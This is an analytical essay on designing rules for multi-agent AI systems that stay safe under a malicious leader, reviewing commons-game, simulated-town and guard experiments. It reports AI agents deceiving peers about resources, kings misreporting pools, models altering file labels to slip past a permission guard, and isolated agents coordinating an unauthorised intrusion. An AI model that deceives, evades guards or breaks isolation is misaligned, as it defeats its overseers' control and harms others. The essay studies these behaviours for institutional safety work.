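# Designing institutions for AI agents that stay safe when the most powerful actor is malicious

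## What it means for an institution to be safe whoever holds the most power

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly planning, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and observing the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. One company may own every agent in such a system, or agents with different owners may meet on a marketplace or the open internet, where nobody controls them all.

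Agents that deal with one another regularly need rules. According to Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, these rules settle which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how conflicts end and what follows a violation. The rules and whatever enforces them are the group's institution. Designing one is much harder when one agent, or one owner of many agents, holds far more power than the rest and nobody can be sure what it wants. An institution is safe against its most powerful actor if the outcome stays acceptable whatever that actor wants.

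### Where power comes from

Power over a collective of agents has four sources. The most obvious is resources, such as money, computing time and votes. The second is the actions that the rules permit, since an agent that alone may delete files or approve payments has power even if it owns nothing. The third is knowing more than the other agents, for instance by seeing their bids before making its own. The fourth is control of the rules or the computer that applies them, which an actor can often use to give itself the other three. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, draws a similar list from research on human institutions, and found in simulations that whether a shared resource survives depends largely on its most powerful agent.

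Computer security has long dealt with a version of this problem, which *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes as granting enough authority for the work without concentrating it needlessly in one participant. In a coding system, for example, one party may approve a change, another carry it out and a third review it. This division gives little protection if the same owner controls all three, so the most powerful actor may be an owner rather than any single agent.

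### Benevolent, selfish and malicious

An actor's temperament is what it is disposed to do with its power. A benevolent actor uses it for the good of the collective. A selfish actor seeks its own gain, and so responds to rewards and penalties. A malicious actor is willing to harm others even when it also loses by doing so. These words describe only conduct, not what an AI system feels.

Researchers who study networks of mutually distrustful computers use nearly the same three types. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) models altruistic agents, who follow the prescribed procedure; rational agents, who maximise their own payoff; and Byzantine agents, who may deviate in any way, from random faults to coordinated attack. It applies the model to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose participants are supposed to check every transaction.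 Checking takes effort, so each participant would rather leave it to the others. The paper proves that fines, combined with deliberate errors that expose anyone who approves without looking, make honest checking the best choice for rational agents. The fines do not change how Byzantine agents behave, and the proof assumes that there are not too many of them.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose an act brings the actor a gain *g*, does harm *h* to others, and leads with probability *p* to a penalty *F*. Let *m* be the weight that the actor puts on harm to others: negative for a benevolent actor, zero for a selfish one, positive for a malicious one. The actor goes ahead when

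*g* + *m* × *h* > *p* × *F*.

A selfish actor gives no weight to the harm it causes, so the penalty deters it whenever the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, exceeds its gain, *g*. Suppose the gain is 80 and the actor has a 50% chance of receiving a penalty of 210. The expected penalty is 105, which is enough to deter the selfish actor. A malicious actor that values the harm at 30 goes ahead, because its total benefit is 110.

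A large enough penalty would stop that actor too, but no penalty can take more than the actor has to lose, so an actor that cares enough about doing harm will accept even the largest possible penalty. Power makes deterrence harder, because a wealthy actor can absorb a larger fine and an actor that controls the judge can reduce *p* to zero.

Some writers doubt that penalties can work on AI agents at all. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that such agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, and that designing them to do so could backfire, because an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that an agent can be goal-oriented without fear or desire, so long as its behavior tends to bring about certain states of affairs. On that view, a penalty that interferes with those goals could change what the agent does. That seems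 right in principle, but Reid and colleagues note that in practice agents' identities are transient, which leaves no lasting agent to threaten with dismissal or liability.

### Deterrents and hard limits

A deterrent discourages a harmful act but leaves it possible, while a hard limit prevents anyone from carrying it out. Computer scientists have an older name for hard limits, "regimentation". *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) contrasts sanctioning, which discourages violations, with regimentation, which makes them impossible but takes away some of the agents' autonomy.

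Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared the two in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could punch, intimidate and rob one another and set fire to buildings. Each set of rules had five runs:

| Rules | Crimes |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 |
| Deterrent: sanctions after a report that witnesses may prove | 267 |
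| Deterrent: sanctions after a report that a signed record proves | 260 |
| Hard limit: the software refuses every crime command | 0 (37 attempts refused) |

This study did not test the deterrents well, because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime and few did. In a further study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report from anywhere, and agents filed about one report for every three crimes. There were 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 with witness testimony. Sanctions did not deter one agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and who received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

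Anchor's crimes don't quite show that it was the malicious actor in the algebra above, because a purely selfish agent would also have kept committing them. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, the town's measure of standing, and a proven report took away 210. At the observed reporting rate, the expected penalty was about 69 even if every report was proven, which was less than the gain. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable. Better evidence of something other than selfishness comes from runs in which Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence. A selfish agent should then have committed fewer crimes, but crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three. Six noisy pairs with one model don't settle whether Anchor was malicious, though the hard limit held without anyone having to know.

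Two institutions can also produce the same safety record in different ways. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave AI models a confidential file and a tempting but forbidden option, sending it to a specialist at another organisation. A detailed written rule in the model's instructions led to no violations in 384 episodes. So did a guard, a program that checked each action against the file's original permissions. No model tried to break the written rule, whereas models tried to get past the guard in 51 episodes and failed. The written rule relied on the tested models being willing to follow it, and it could not have stopped a model that was unwilling.

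A hard limit can fail if it relies on information the model can change. A weaker guard in the same experiment checked the file's current label instead of its original permissions. It let 22 violations through, all in scenarios where the model could first alter the file to make the transfer look permissible.

Hard limits have other weaknesses. They leave no room for justified exceptions; *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who speeds in an emergency. They are also often impossible to build. Software can refuse a command to steal, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that theirs cannot determine whether a permitted message misleads its reader. Physical systems raise a similar difficulty. A designer can block a forbidden command but cannot guarantee the physical state that the rule was meant to protect, according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents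 in the built environment* (2026).

Some sanctions deter agents that respond to deterrence and contain those that do not. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, relies on sanctions of this kind, such as slowing an agent down, suspending its privileges and finally banning it. A ban works on a malicious agent because it removes the agent's means of doing harm, but it comes only after the first offence, which is too late if that offence is ruinous.

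### Scoring an institution by its worst leader

Write W(*r*, *t*) for the value of the outcome under rules *r* when the most powerful actor has temperament *t*. The value can be whatever the collective cares about, such as income or the number of surviving members. Two quantities then describe how far a set of rules relies on the character of its leader:

- worst-case value of *r* = the minimum of W(*r*, *t*) over *t*
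- dependence on temperament of *r* = the maximum of W(*r*, *t*) over *t*, minus the minimum

The minimum covers all three temperaments because malice does not always produce the worst result. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) analyses a game in which computer owners decide whether to install anti-virus software. Malicious players usually made the overall outcome worse, but they could improve it when the selfish players were highly risk-averse.

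Consider two invented sets of rules, A and B.

| | Benevolent leader | Selfish leader | Malicious leader | Worst-case value | Dependence on temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rules B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 10 |

Suppose that 90% of leaders are benevolent, 9% selfish and 1% malicious. Then A is worth 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 0 = 95.4 on average, and B is worth 0.90 × 80 + 0.09 × 75 + 0.01 × 70 = 79.45. A has the higher average, although B has a better worst case (70 rather than 0). If every leader is either benevolent or malicious, and *q* is the chance of malice, A averages 100 − 100*q* and B averages 80 − 10*q*. B then has the higher average once *q* exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. That is a high chance of malice, so the case for B looks rather weak for a single leader.

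It looks stronger over a succession of leaders. If each of 50 leaders independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The effect on the ranking depends on what the zero in the table represents. If it represents one bad term, after which the collective recovers, A keeps its higher average. If it represents a collapse that permanently ends the collective, A's expected total over the 50 leaders is about 3,770 and B's is about 3,970, so B ranks higher even though the probabilities are the same.

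All of this assumes the 1% figure, and for AI agents it is hard to see where such a figure would come from. An owner can change an agent's conduct by rewriting its instructions, which the other parties don't control. Levy (2002), in *Robust Institutions*, recommends worst-case reasoning when, as here, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Levy calls an institution robust if the loss is bounded when the ideal assumption behind it fails, which is close to requiring low dependence on temperament. Levy uses an example from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in which a client hires a builder they believe is honest but still has the contract drafted as if the builder were a cheat.

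*Are Two Knaves Better than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) traces this way of thinking to David Hume's maxim that constitution-makers should suppose every man a knave. It also states the asymmetry behind the maxim: rules for knaves waste some efficiency if people turn out to be angels, but rules for angels fail badly if people turn out to be knaves. Low dependence is not enough, though. Rules that yield 10 under every leader have a dependence of zero, but everyone would be better off under B.

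One experiment comes close to measuring W directly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided ten agents among three organisations and compared two designs. In the first, one organisation hosted the platform, refused the crime commands and kept the only log. In the second, an action took effect only after the other organisations' computers had each checked it. When the host was honest, neither design allowed any crimes. The host then let its own agents' crimes through, erased them from the log and filed false accusations against the other organisations' agents. The central platform now allowed 71 crimes and punished innocent agents 55 times. Under the same attack, the design with shared checks allowed no crimes and no false convictions.

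A trial with an honest host would have given no reason to prefer one design over another. The central platform's hard limit bound everyone except the platform's operator. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues say, the result follows from how the software works. They also helped design the system that performed best, and their agents had no means of attacking it.

In the experiments in *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026), safety depended on both the rules and the agents' dispositions. Three agents paid into a common fund, and a rule decided who would be eliminated if the fund fell short. Changing only this rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the AI model. But eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the least safe for four others. A ranking of rules is therefore of little use unless it specifies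 which agents will live under them. Because Chen changed the whole population at once, the results do not isolate the effect of a leader.

### Institutional design as a part of AI research

Most AI research concerns individual models. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, November 2026) argues that the field must also make the design of institutions a distinct focus, because aligning each model does not ensure a good collective result. The paper opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

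Törnberg proposes seven principles, mostly from research on human institutions. Participants who benefit from shared goods should contribute to them. Those in authority should answer for their decisions, and others should be able to contest them. Functions that call for different standards should be separate, and judgments should be independent. Institutions should reward criticism and correction, humans should set the goals, and the rules should change as evidence comes in. The principle about authority applies most directly to a powerful actor, but it has limits. Törnberg acknowledges that promotion based on past performance can concentrate power among established evaluators, and that appeals can repeat the bias they are meant to correct.

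Törnberg also warns against assuming that any of these principles will work for AI agents. Human institutions rely on lasting identities, reputation and reciprocity. Operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, and agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways, so accountability has to rest with identifiable people or organisations. The warning applies more to deterrents than to hard limits, because a deterrent depends on how the agent responds to it, while software that blocks a command will block it whoever sends it.

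As a remedy, Törnberg proposes experiments that put matched populations of agents under different rules and compare what they achieve and whether they keep to human purposes. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that Törnberg runs, is meant as an illustration. Matched populations would isolate the effect of the rules, *r*, but they would also hold temperament, *t*, fixed. Testing safety against the most powerful actor therefore also requires running the same rules again under a leader with different aims. Törnberg calls for adversarial testing but does not single out the strongest participant as the one to vary.

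## Commons experiments with a boss, a king or an elected leader

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery or a budget of computing time, that every member of a group may draw on and that collapses if they take too much. Games built around such a resource are useful for studying power because an experimenter can give one player greater rights over the stock and leave the other rules unchanged. Economists first did this with students, and the games have since been used to test AI agents.

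### The original game with people

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, divided 280 students into anonymous groups of four, each of which played one game once. In 36 of the 70 groups, the players shared a pool worth $120. A player who took *z* dollars from the pool kept only a third of that amount, and the four players split whatever remained equally. With *R* for the remainder, each player earned

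*z*/3 + *R*/4.

Leaving $3 in the pool is worth 75 cents to each of the four players, or $3 altogether. Taking it is worth $1 to the taker and nothing to anyone else. A selfish player therefore takes the money, gaining 25 cents and costing the other three a total of $2.25. The group earns $120 if nobody takes anything and $40 if all four players take $30 each.

The groups differed in how much power one player had:

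- Equal players (9 groups). All four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each.
- A boss (8 groups). Three workers chose first. The boss saw what they had taken and then chose, with the same $30 limit.
- A king (19 groups). Three peasants chose first, with a $30 limit. The king saw what they had taken and could then take everything that remained.

Groups with a boss earned less on average than groups of equals, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.71). With only 17 groups in those two conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Groups with a king earned significantly less than either. The published averages imply that peasants took about $17 each, which left about $70, and that kings then took about $48 of that $70. A group with a king therefore earned about $55, not far above the $40 minimum. A purely selfish king would have taken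 all $70, so the human kings held back somewhat.

The other 34 groups played a matching game with private money. Each player began with $10 and could pay into a fund that tripled every contribution and split the total equally, which made the possible earnings the same as in the pool game. Kings in this version could take what the others had paid in, but on average they took only 63 cents. Kings in the pool game took the $30 that anyone could take plus another $18. Cox and colleagues attribute the gap to reciprocity, because kings see peasants as generous when they pay in their own money and as grasping when they draw on a common pool, even if both leave the king with the same options. The researchers doubled the number of king groups after they noticed the difference, which makes a false positive more likely.

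### The same game with language models

GovSim, an earlier commons game for language models, had no powerful player. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran it in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. In the game, five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 months and can talk after each harvest. The stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons, and collapses if it falls below 5. The rerun confirmed that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the lake. Smaller models failed unless their instructions spelled out what would happen if everyone took too much. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to behave the same way.

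Borah's finding that a shared resource depends largely on its most powerful agent comes from SovSim, a simulation that adds the boss and the king. Four agents, all running on the same model, play for up to 12 rounds. The pool starts at $120, which is also its maximum. After each round, whatever remains doubles up to that limit, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Earnings follow the formula from the human experiment. The group can take $60 a round indefinitely because the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. In general, a pool of size *P* can sustain a total take of *P*/2, or *P*/8 for each of the four agents if they share equally.

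The boss and the king have the same rights as in the human game. In a fourth condition, the king is also the only player who sees the true size of the pool. The king announces a figure before the peasants choose, and they know it may be false. Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
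|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models (of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

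Averaged over the models, the survival rate fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport the pool. The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to have caused these drops, because the results barely changed when Borah repeated the king condition for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names such as "Agent D".

The $30 cap on the boss made a large difference. In the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. The cap is a hard limit that the boss cannot exceed, although Borah likens it to a graduated sanction, meaning a penalty that grows with the offence.

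Letting the king misreport the size of the pool did less additional damage. Kings played by the same six models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The figure was usually too low, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. Kings took a larger share of what remained and earnings became more unequal, but the further drop in survival time was not statistically significant. A false announcement does not prove bad intent, since in one run a king played by o3 announced $80 when the pool held $120 and then took nothing.

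### Why the pools collapsed

Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share of what the others had left in it (*r* = −0.86). The rules guarantee part of this correlation, because a king who takes everything ends the game in that round.

The leader's share does not fully explain the outcomes either. GPT-5's bosses and kings took almost the same average share of the remainder (37.3% and 37.5%), but the pool survived every run with a boss and lasted an average of 3.8 rounds with a king. The subordinates behaved differently. GPT-5's workers took more than an equal share in 8% of their decisions, while its peasants did so in 64%.

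The agents' written reasoning suggests why. Peasants running on GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini often argued that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the maximum. This reasoning is sound when nothing limits what the king can take, but acting on it can empty the pool before the king has done anything wrong. Limiting the leader therefore also gives the others less reason to take as much as they can.

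Gemini-3.1-Flash showed the reverse pattern. Its peasants took more than an equal share in every round, but its kings usually took little enough to compensate, and the pool survived. When the king could misreport the pool's size, the pool lasted only three rounds.

Poor arithmetic explains little of this. Borah tested six of the models on the skills the game requires, with 50 questions per test. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in the test, but as king in one run of the game, it took $72 of the $78 that the peasants had left, after comparing only the earnings for that round. o4-mini identified every false announcement in the test, yet its pools lasted 1.2 rounds on average when the king could misreport. Test scores correlated somewhat better with survival among equal agents, but the correlation was not statistically significant with only six models.

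Llama-3.3-70B failed in a more ordinary way. Its peasants worked out the sustainable share and took $15 each in the first round, but its king took $60. The remaining $15 doubled to $30. The peasants then took $9 each, less than before but well above the sustainable share, which had fallen below $4, and the pool collapsed.

Borah also compares these kings with the human ones and concludes that GPT-4o came closest, taking $17.40 in the first round against a human average of $18.16. This misreads the human figure. Cox and colleagues reported kings' choices as $30 minus the amount taken, so human kings took $18.16 more than $30, or about $48 on average. Llama-3.3-70B, which took $60, was therefore the closest of the six. The match means little, because the human kings had no later rounds to protect.

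SovSim is thin evidence in other respects. Borah ran each condition only five times, using a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so the five runs were often almost identical. With more randomness, GPT-4o's pools survived under a king in four runs out of five. The agents could not talk to one another, punish the leader or form alliances, which are among the main ways human communities manage a commons. Borah also did not tell any leader to be malicious. Each leader acted as its model happened to act in that role, so the runs cannot show how well any of these rules would work in the worst case.

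### What a cap on the leader can guarantee

If three peasants and the king each take $15 in every round, the group earns 60/3 + 60 = $80 a round, or $960 over 12 rounds, of which the king gets $240. In the worst case, the peasants still take $15 each but the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round. The game then ends with the group having earned 120/3 = $40, of which the king gets $25.

A selfish king who looks ahead would not do this in the first round. The best plan is to take $15 for 11 rounds and all $75 in the last, which earns 11 × 20 + 25 = $245. GPT-4o's kings did roughly this. They took modest amounts until round 11 and about $75 in round 12, and explained that no rounds would follow. Even equal agents seem to have done this. Groups running on three of the models earned exactly $920 in the equal game, which is the total for 11 sustainable rounds followed by an emptied pool.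 Surviving for 12 rounds therefore does not prove that a leader is benevolent, since a patient selfish leader behaves the same way until the last round.

A king need not be extremely malicious to prefer emptying the pool in the first round. Doing so costs the king $220 (245 − 25) compared with waiting, and it costs the three peasants $660 in total. The game has no penalties, so a king who values each dollar the peasants lose at *m* dollars prefers to empty the pool at once if *m* × 660 > 220, or *m* > 1/3.

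SovSim's $30 cap slows such a leader but does not stop it. Suppose the boss always takes as much as the cap allows and each worker takes only *P*/8, rounded down because the game accepts only multiples of $3.

| Round | Pool at start | Workers take | Boss takes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 66 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 0 |

The pool is empty in round four, and the group has earned $168. The workers could have saved the pool by taking $9 each, because their $27 plus the boss's $30 is $57, which is within the sustainable $60. GPT-5's groups survived this way, with workers taking about $9 and the boss about $30. So a $30 cap lets the workers protect the pool from any boss if they accept a much smaller share. Peasants can't protect it from a king, who can take all $120 even if the peasants take nothing.

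Capping the leader's take at *P*/8 removes the need for that sacrifice. If the other three also take no more than *P*/8 each, the group takes at most half the pool, and doubling what remains restores at least the original amount, whatever the leader wants.

The next table shows the group's earnings over 12 rounds under each rule, assuming the subordinates always keep to their equal share. The benevolent leader takes nothing. The selfish leader takes $15 until the last round, then as much as the rule allows. The malicious leader takes as much as it can in every round.

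| Limit on the leader | Benevolent | Selfish | Malicious | Worst-case value | Dependence on temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 920 | 40 | 40 | 1,040 |
| $30 | 1,080 | 950 | 168 | 168 | 912 |
| *P*/8 | 1,080 | 960 | 960 | 960 | 120 |

The tighter cap does no harm here even if the leader is benevolent, but only because SovSim has no emergencies in which a good leader would need to take more. The cap's guarantee also has two conditions. The first is that software must enforce the cap by refusing larger requests and measuring the pool itself. If the software relied on the king's announcement, he could falsely claim that the pool held $600 and receive a limit of $75.

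The other condition is that the subordinates keep to their shares. If the three subordinates take $30 each, only $30 is left in the pool, and they can empty it in the next round even if the leader takes nothing. A designer who trusts nobody would have to apply the same cap to all four agents.

### Choosing the leader by election

A group can also try to protect itself by choosing its leader well. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an extended version of GovSim. In most runs, eight agents fish from a lake for up to six cycles. After each harvest the stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to 100 tons. Four of the agents are candidates and the other four vote. In every cycle each candidate writes an agenda, the candidate with the most votes wins, and the winner's agenda guides the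 harvest and discussion that follow. Only the leader sees exactly what everyone caught, and the leader may misreport it. Leaders have no special right to fish, but no agent's catch is capped.

Unlike in SovSim, the candidates have different temperaments. Altruistic and prosocial candidates value the group's catch, and individualistic ones care only about their own. Competitive candidates are instructed to maximise their own outcomes and minimise other people's, which comes close to malice. The scale that defines them implies that they weight lowering others' outcomes about 0.2 to 1 times as heavily as raising their own.

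For comparison, Faulkner and colleagues ran groups with one permanent leader and groups with none. They also ran every setting twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with permission to conceal or manipulate information. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with welfare measured as the group's total catch in tons.

| Leadership | Welfare, honest | Cycles survived, honest | Welfare, deception allowed | Cycles survived, deception allowed |
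|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 197.0 | 5.2 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 192.0 | 5.5 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 123.5 | 2.0 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Elected, one candidate of each type | 179.4 | 3.9 | 182.1 | 4.6 |
| Elected, mostly group-minded candidates | 185.5 | 5.6 | 198.6 | 6.0 |
| Elected, mostly self-interested candidates | 170.7 | 3.9 | 121.9 | 1.8 |
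| No leader | 118.1 | 1.9 | 117.5 | 1.9 |

The runs with permanent leaders come close to directly measuring how much the outcome depends on the leader's temperament. With honest agents, the best and worst permanent leaders differed by about 119 tons. Under a permanent competitive leader, the lake lasted no more than 1.5 cycles on average in any setting, with any of the three models.

Elections narrowed the gap in welfare between different mixes of candidates to about 15 tons when agents were honest. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader still did better than any group that held elections, so voting improved the worst outcome but lowered the best one. When agents could deceive, the gap between candidate mixes grew to about 77 tons, so elections gave much weaker protection. Every mix included at least one prosocial candidate, so voters always had a good option.

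Faulkner and colleagues report that, over all 640 runs, elected leadership raised welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their detailed results, which give gains of about 43% and 58% when the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty setting are weighted equally. The benefit also varied a lot. Groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4.1 always emptied the lake in the first cycle without a leader, and lasted 5.6 cycles on average with honest elections. Groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly survived without a leader, so elections raised their catch but had little effect on their survival.

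It isn't clear that voting caused these gains. In an elected group of eight, half of the agents are candidates with assigned personalities, and the altruistic and prosocial ones catch little for themselves. A leaderless group consists entirely of neutral agents, so some of the improvement may come from having more restrained fishers on the lake. Keeping the same candidates but picking the leader by lot would test whether voting itself makes a difference.

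Voters could usually tell good candidates from bad ones. Candidates had instructions not to reveal their personality type, so voters judged them by their agendas and by what they remembered of earlier cycles. In groups with one candidate of each type, the prosocial and altruistic candidates consistently won the most votes, and competitive candidates often received none. Gemini voters were less reliable and gave individualistic candidates considerable support in some conditions, particularly when deception was allowed.

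This was probably an easier test than a determined malicious actor would pose. Faulkner and colleagues used another model to classify what permanent leaders said in discussion, and it rated 71% of the prosocial leaders' statements as cooperative, compared with 36% of the competitive leaders'. The competitive leaders' figure was still 36% when deception was allowed, so they evidently made little effort to sound prosocial. An agent that campaigned as prosocial and then fished competitively could empty the lake before the next vote.

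A malicious agent does not have to win the election to do harm. When all eight agents fish from a full lake, the sustainable catch is about 6 tons each. In the GPT-4o groups with mostly self-interested candidates and deception allowed, the competitive candidate caught an average of 23.6 tons a cycle. Voters could refuse to elect such a candidate, but they could not stop it from fishing.

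## Emergence World: the same rules with different AI models

Emergence World is a simulated town that the New York company Emergence AI built for AI agents. Its voters have much more power than those in Faulkner and colleagues' fishing groups. A large enough majority can rewrite the constitution, redistribute money or delete another agent.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of this town, each of which ran for 15 days with ten agents. The copies had the same characters, rules, starting money and catalogue of more than 120 tools, and differed only in their AI models. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues chose these models partly for their low cost, and newer ones have since replaced them.

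Agents have to work to stay alive. Their energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its work at a regular contest, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. Each agent also has a job, and some of their instructions allow or encourage conflict. Flora, the resource strategist, may use money to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Anchor, the conflict mediator, has a profile that calls for conflict, and committed most of the crimes in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations.

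### How the town governs itself

A decision goes through four steps:

1. An agent submits a proposal at the town hall.
2. The Town Hall Administrator, a separate language model that the residents cannot see, checks that the proposal is clear and does not duplicate another.
3. The agents vote. The proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents support it, and the proposer's support counts automatically. In a full town of ten, the proposer therefore needs six more votes.
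4. The Administrator carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, create or remove an agent, add a tool or change important settings of the simulation.

A 70% threshold prevents a small faction from changing the rules, but it also lets a minority block change. In a town of ten, four agents can stop any proposal. If the threshold counts only living agents, the number needed to block a proposal falls as agents die. With six agents left, a proposal needs five votes, so two agents can block it. With three left, it needs all three votes, so any one agent can block it.

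### What the software prevents and what the rules only forbid

Some limits in Emergence World are hard. An agent can vote only at the town hall, file a complaint only at the police station, and start a joint activity only with a partner who has agreed to it.

The rules call violence, theft and arson crimes, but every agent has the tools to commit them. A thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten. A fire closes a building for four hours. Akkil and colleagues left these tools in deliberately, to create moral dilemmas and see what the agents would do. The instructions called physical violence criminal but also listed asserting dominance physically as a way to restore Influence, which gave agents a reason to be violent.

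Agents could report a crime to the police, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who studied the published records of the runs, found that complaints had no effect and that no crime led to punishment. The town therefore had no hard limit on the most harmful acts and no automatic deterrent against them. Residents could only try to sanction or expel an offender by vote.

That remedy was itself open to attack. A persistent thief could starve opponents by stealing the credits they need to recharge, which would shrink the electorate. An arsonist could burn the town hall, the only place where agents can vote. The rules allow both attacks, although Akkil and colleagues don't report either one happening. A voting rule gives little protection unless the software also prevents powerful agents from attacking the voters.

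### Five different outcomes

The crime totals in the table come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own report on the experiment. The other figures come mainly from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Survivors (of 10) | Crimes | Proposals and votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate voting, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
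| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Heavy voting, about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0 (all died within about 4 days) | 183 | A few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all died within 7 days) | 2 | Some proposals, no votes | 0 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the 98% figure may overstate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's, and the average proposal received 5.7. Agents that had not voted when a proposal passed left no record of their views on it.

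Akkil and colleagues compared agents' statements with payment records and found 18 cases in the Claude town, which had no crime, of an agent lying about its resources, typically by begging for credits while it still had some. That was more than in any other town, although a single lie sent to five agents counted five times. Akkil and colleagues say that the experiment does not support a ranking of models, although Angelo (2026) presented it as one in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

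Agents also tried to buy votes. They made about 25 offers in the Grok town alone, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was an exchange of votes without money, and in the other the recipient later returned the credits. Agents therefore could not easily buy votes in these towns, though none had enough money for this to be a proper test.

### How the models behaved in the mixed town

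Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents in the mixed town. (Emergence AI's total is higher, at 352, and neither account explains the difference.) The rules gave Flora and Mira no special rights, and they became the town's most dangerous agents by using tools that every agent had.

The next table shows violations as a percentage of all actions.

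| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI concludes from the Claude figures that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three of the 8,168 actions taken by the two Claude agents. All three were by Kade, who threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice on day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and set fire to the library. This looks more like retaliation against one attacker than the adoption of a new norm.

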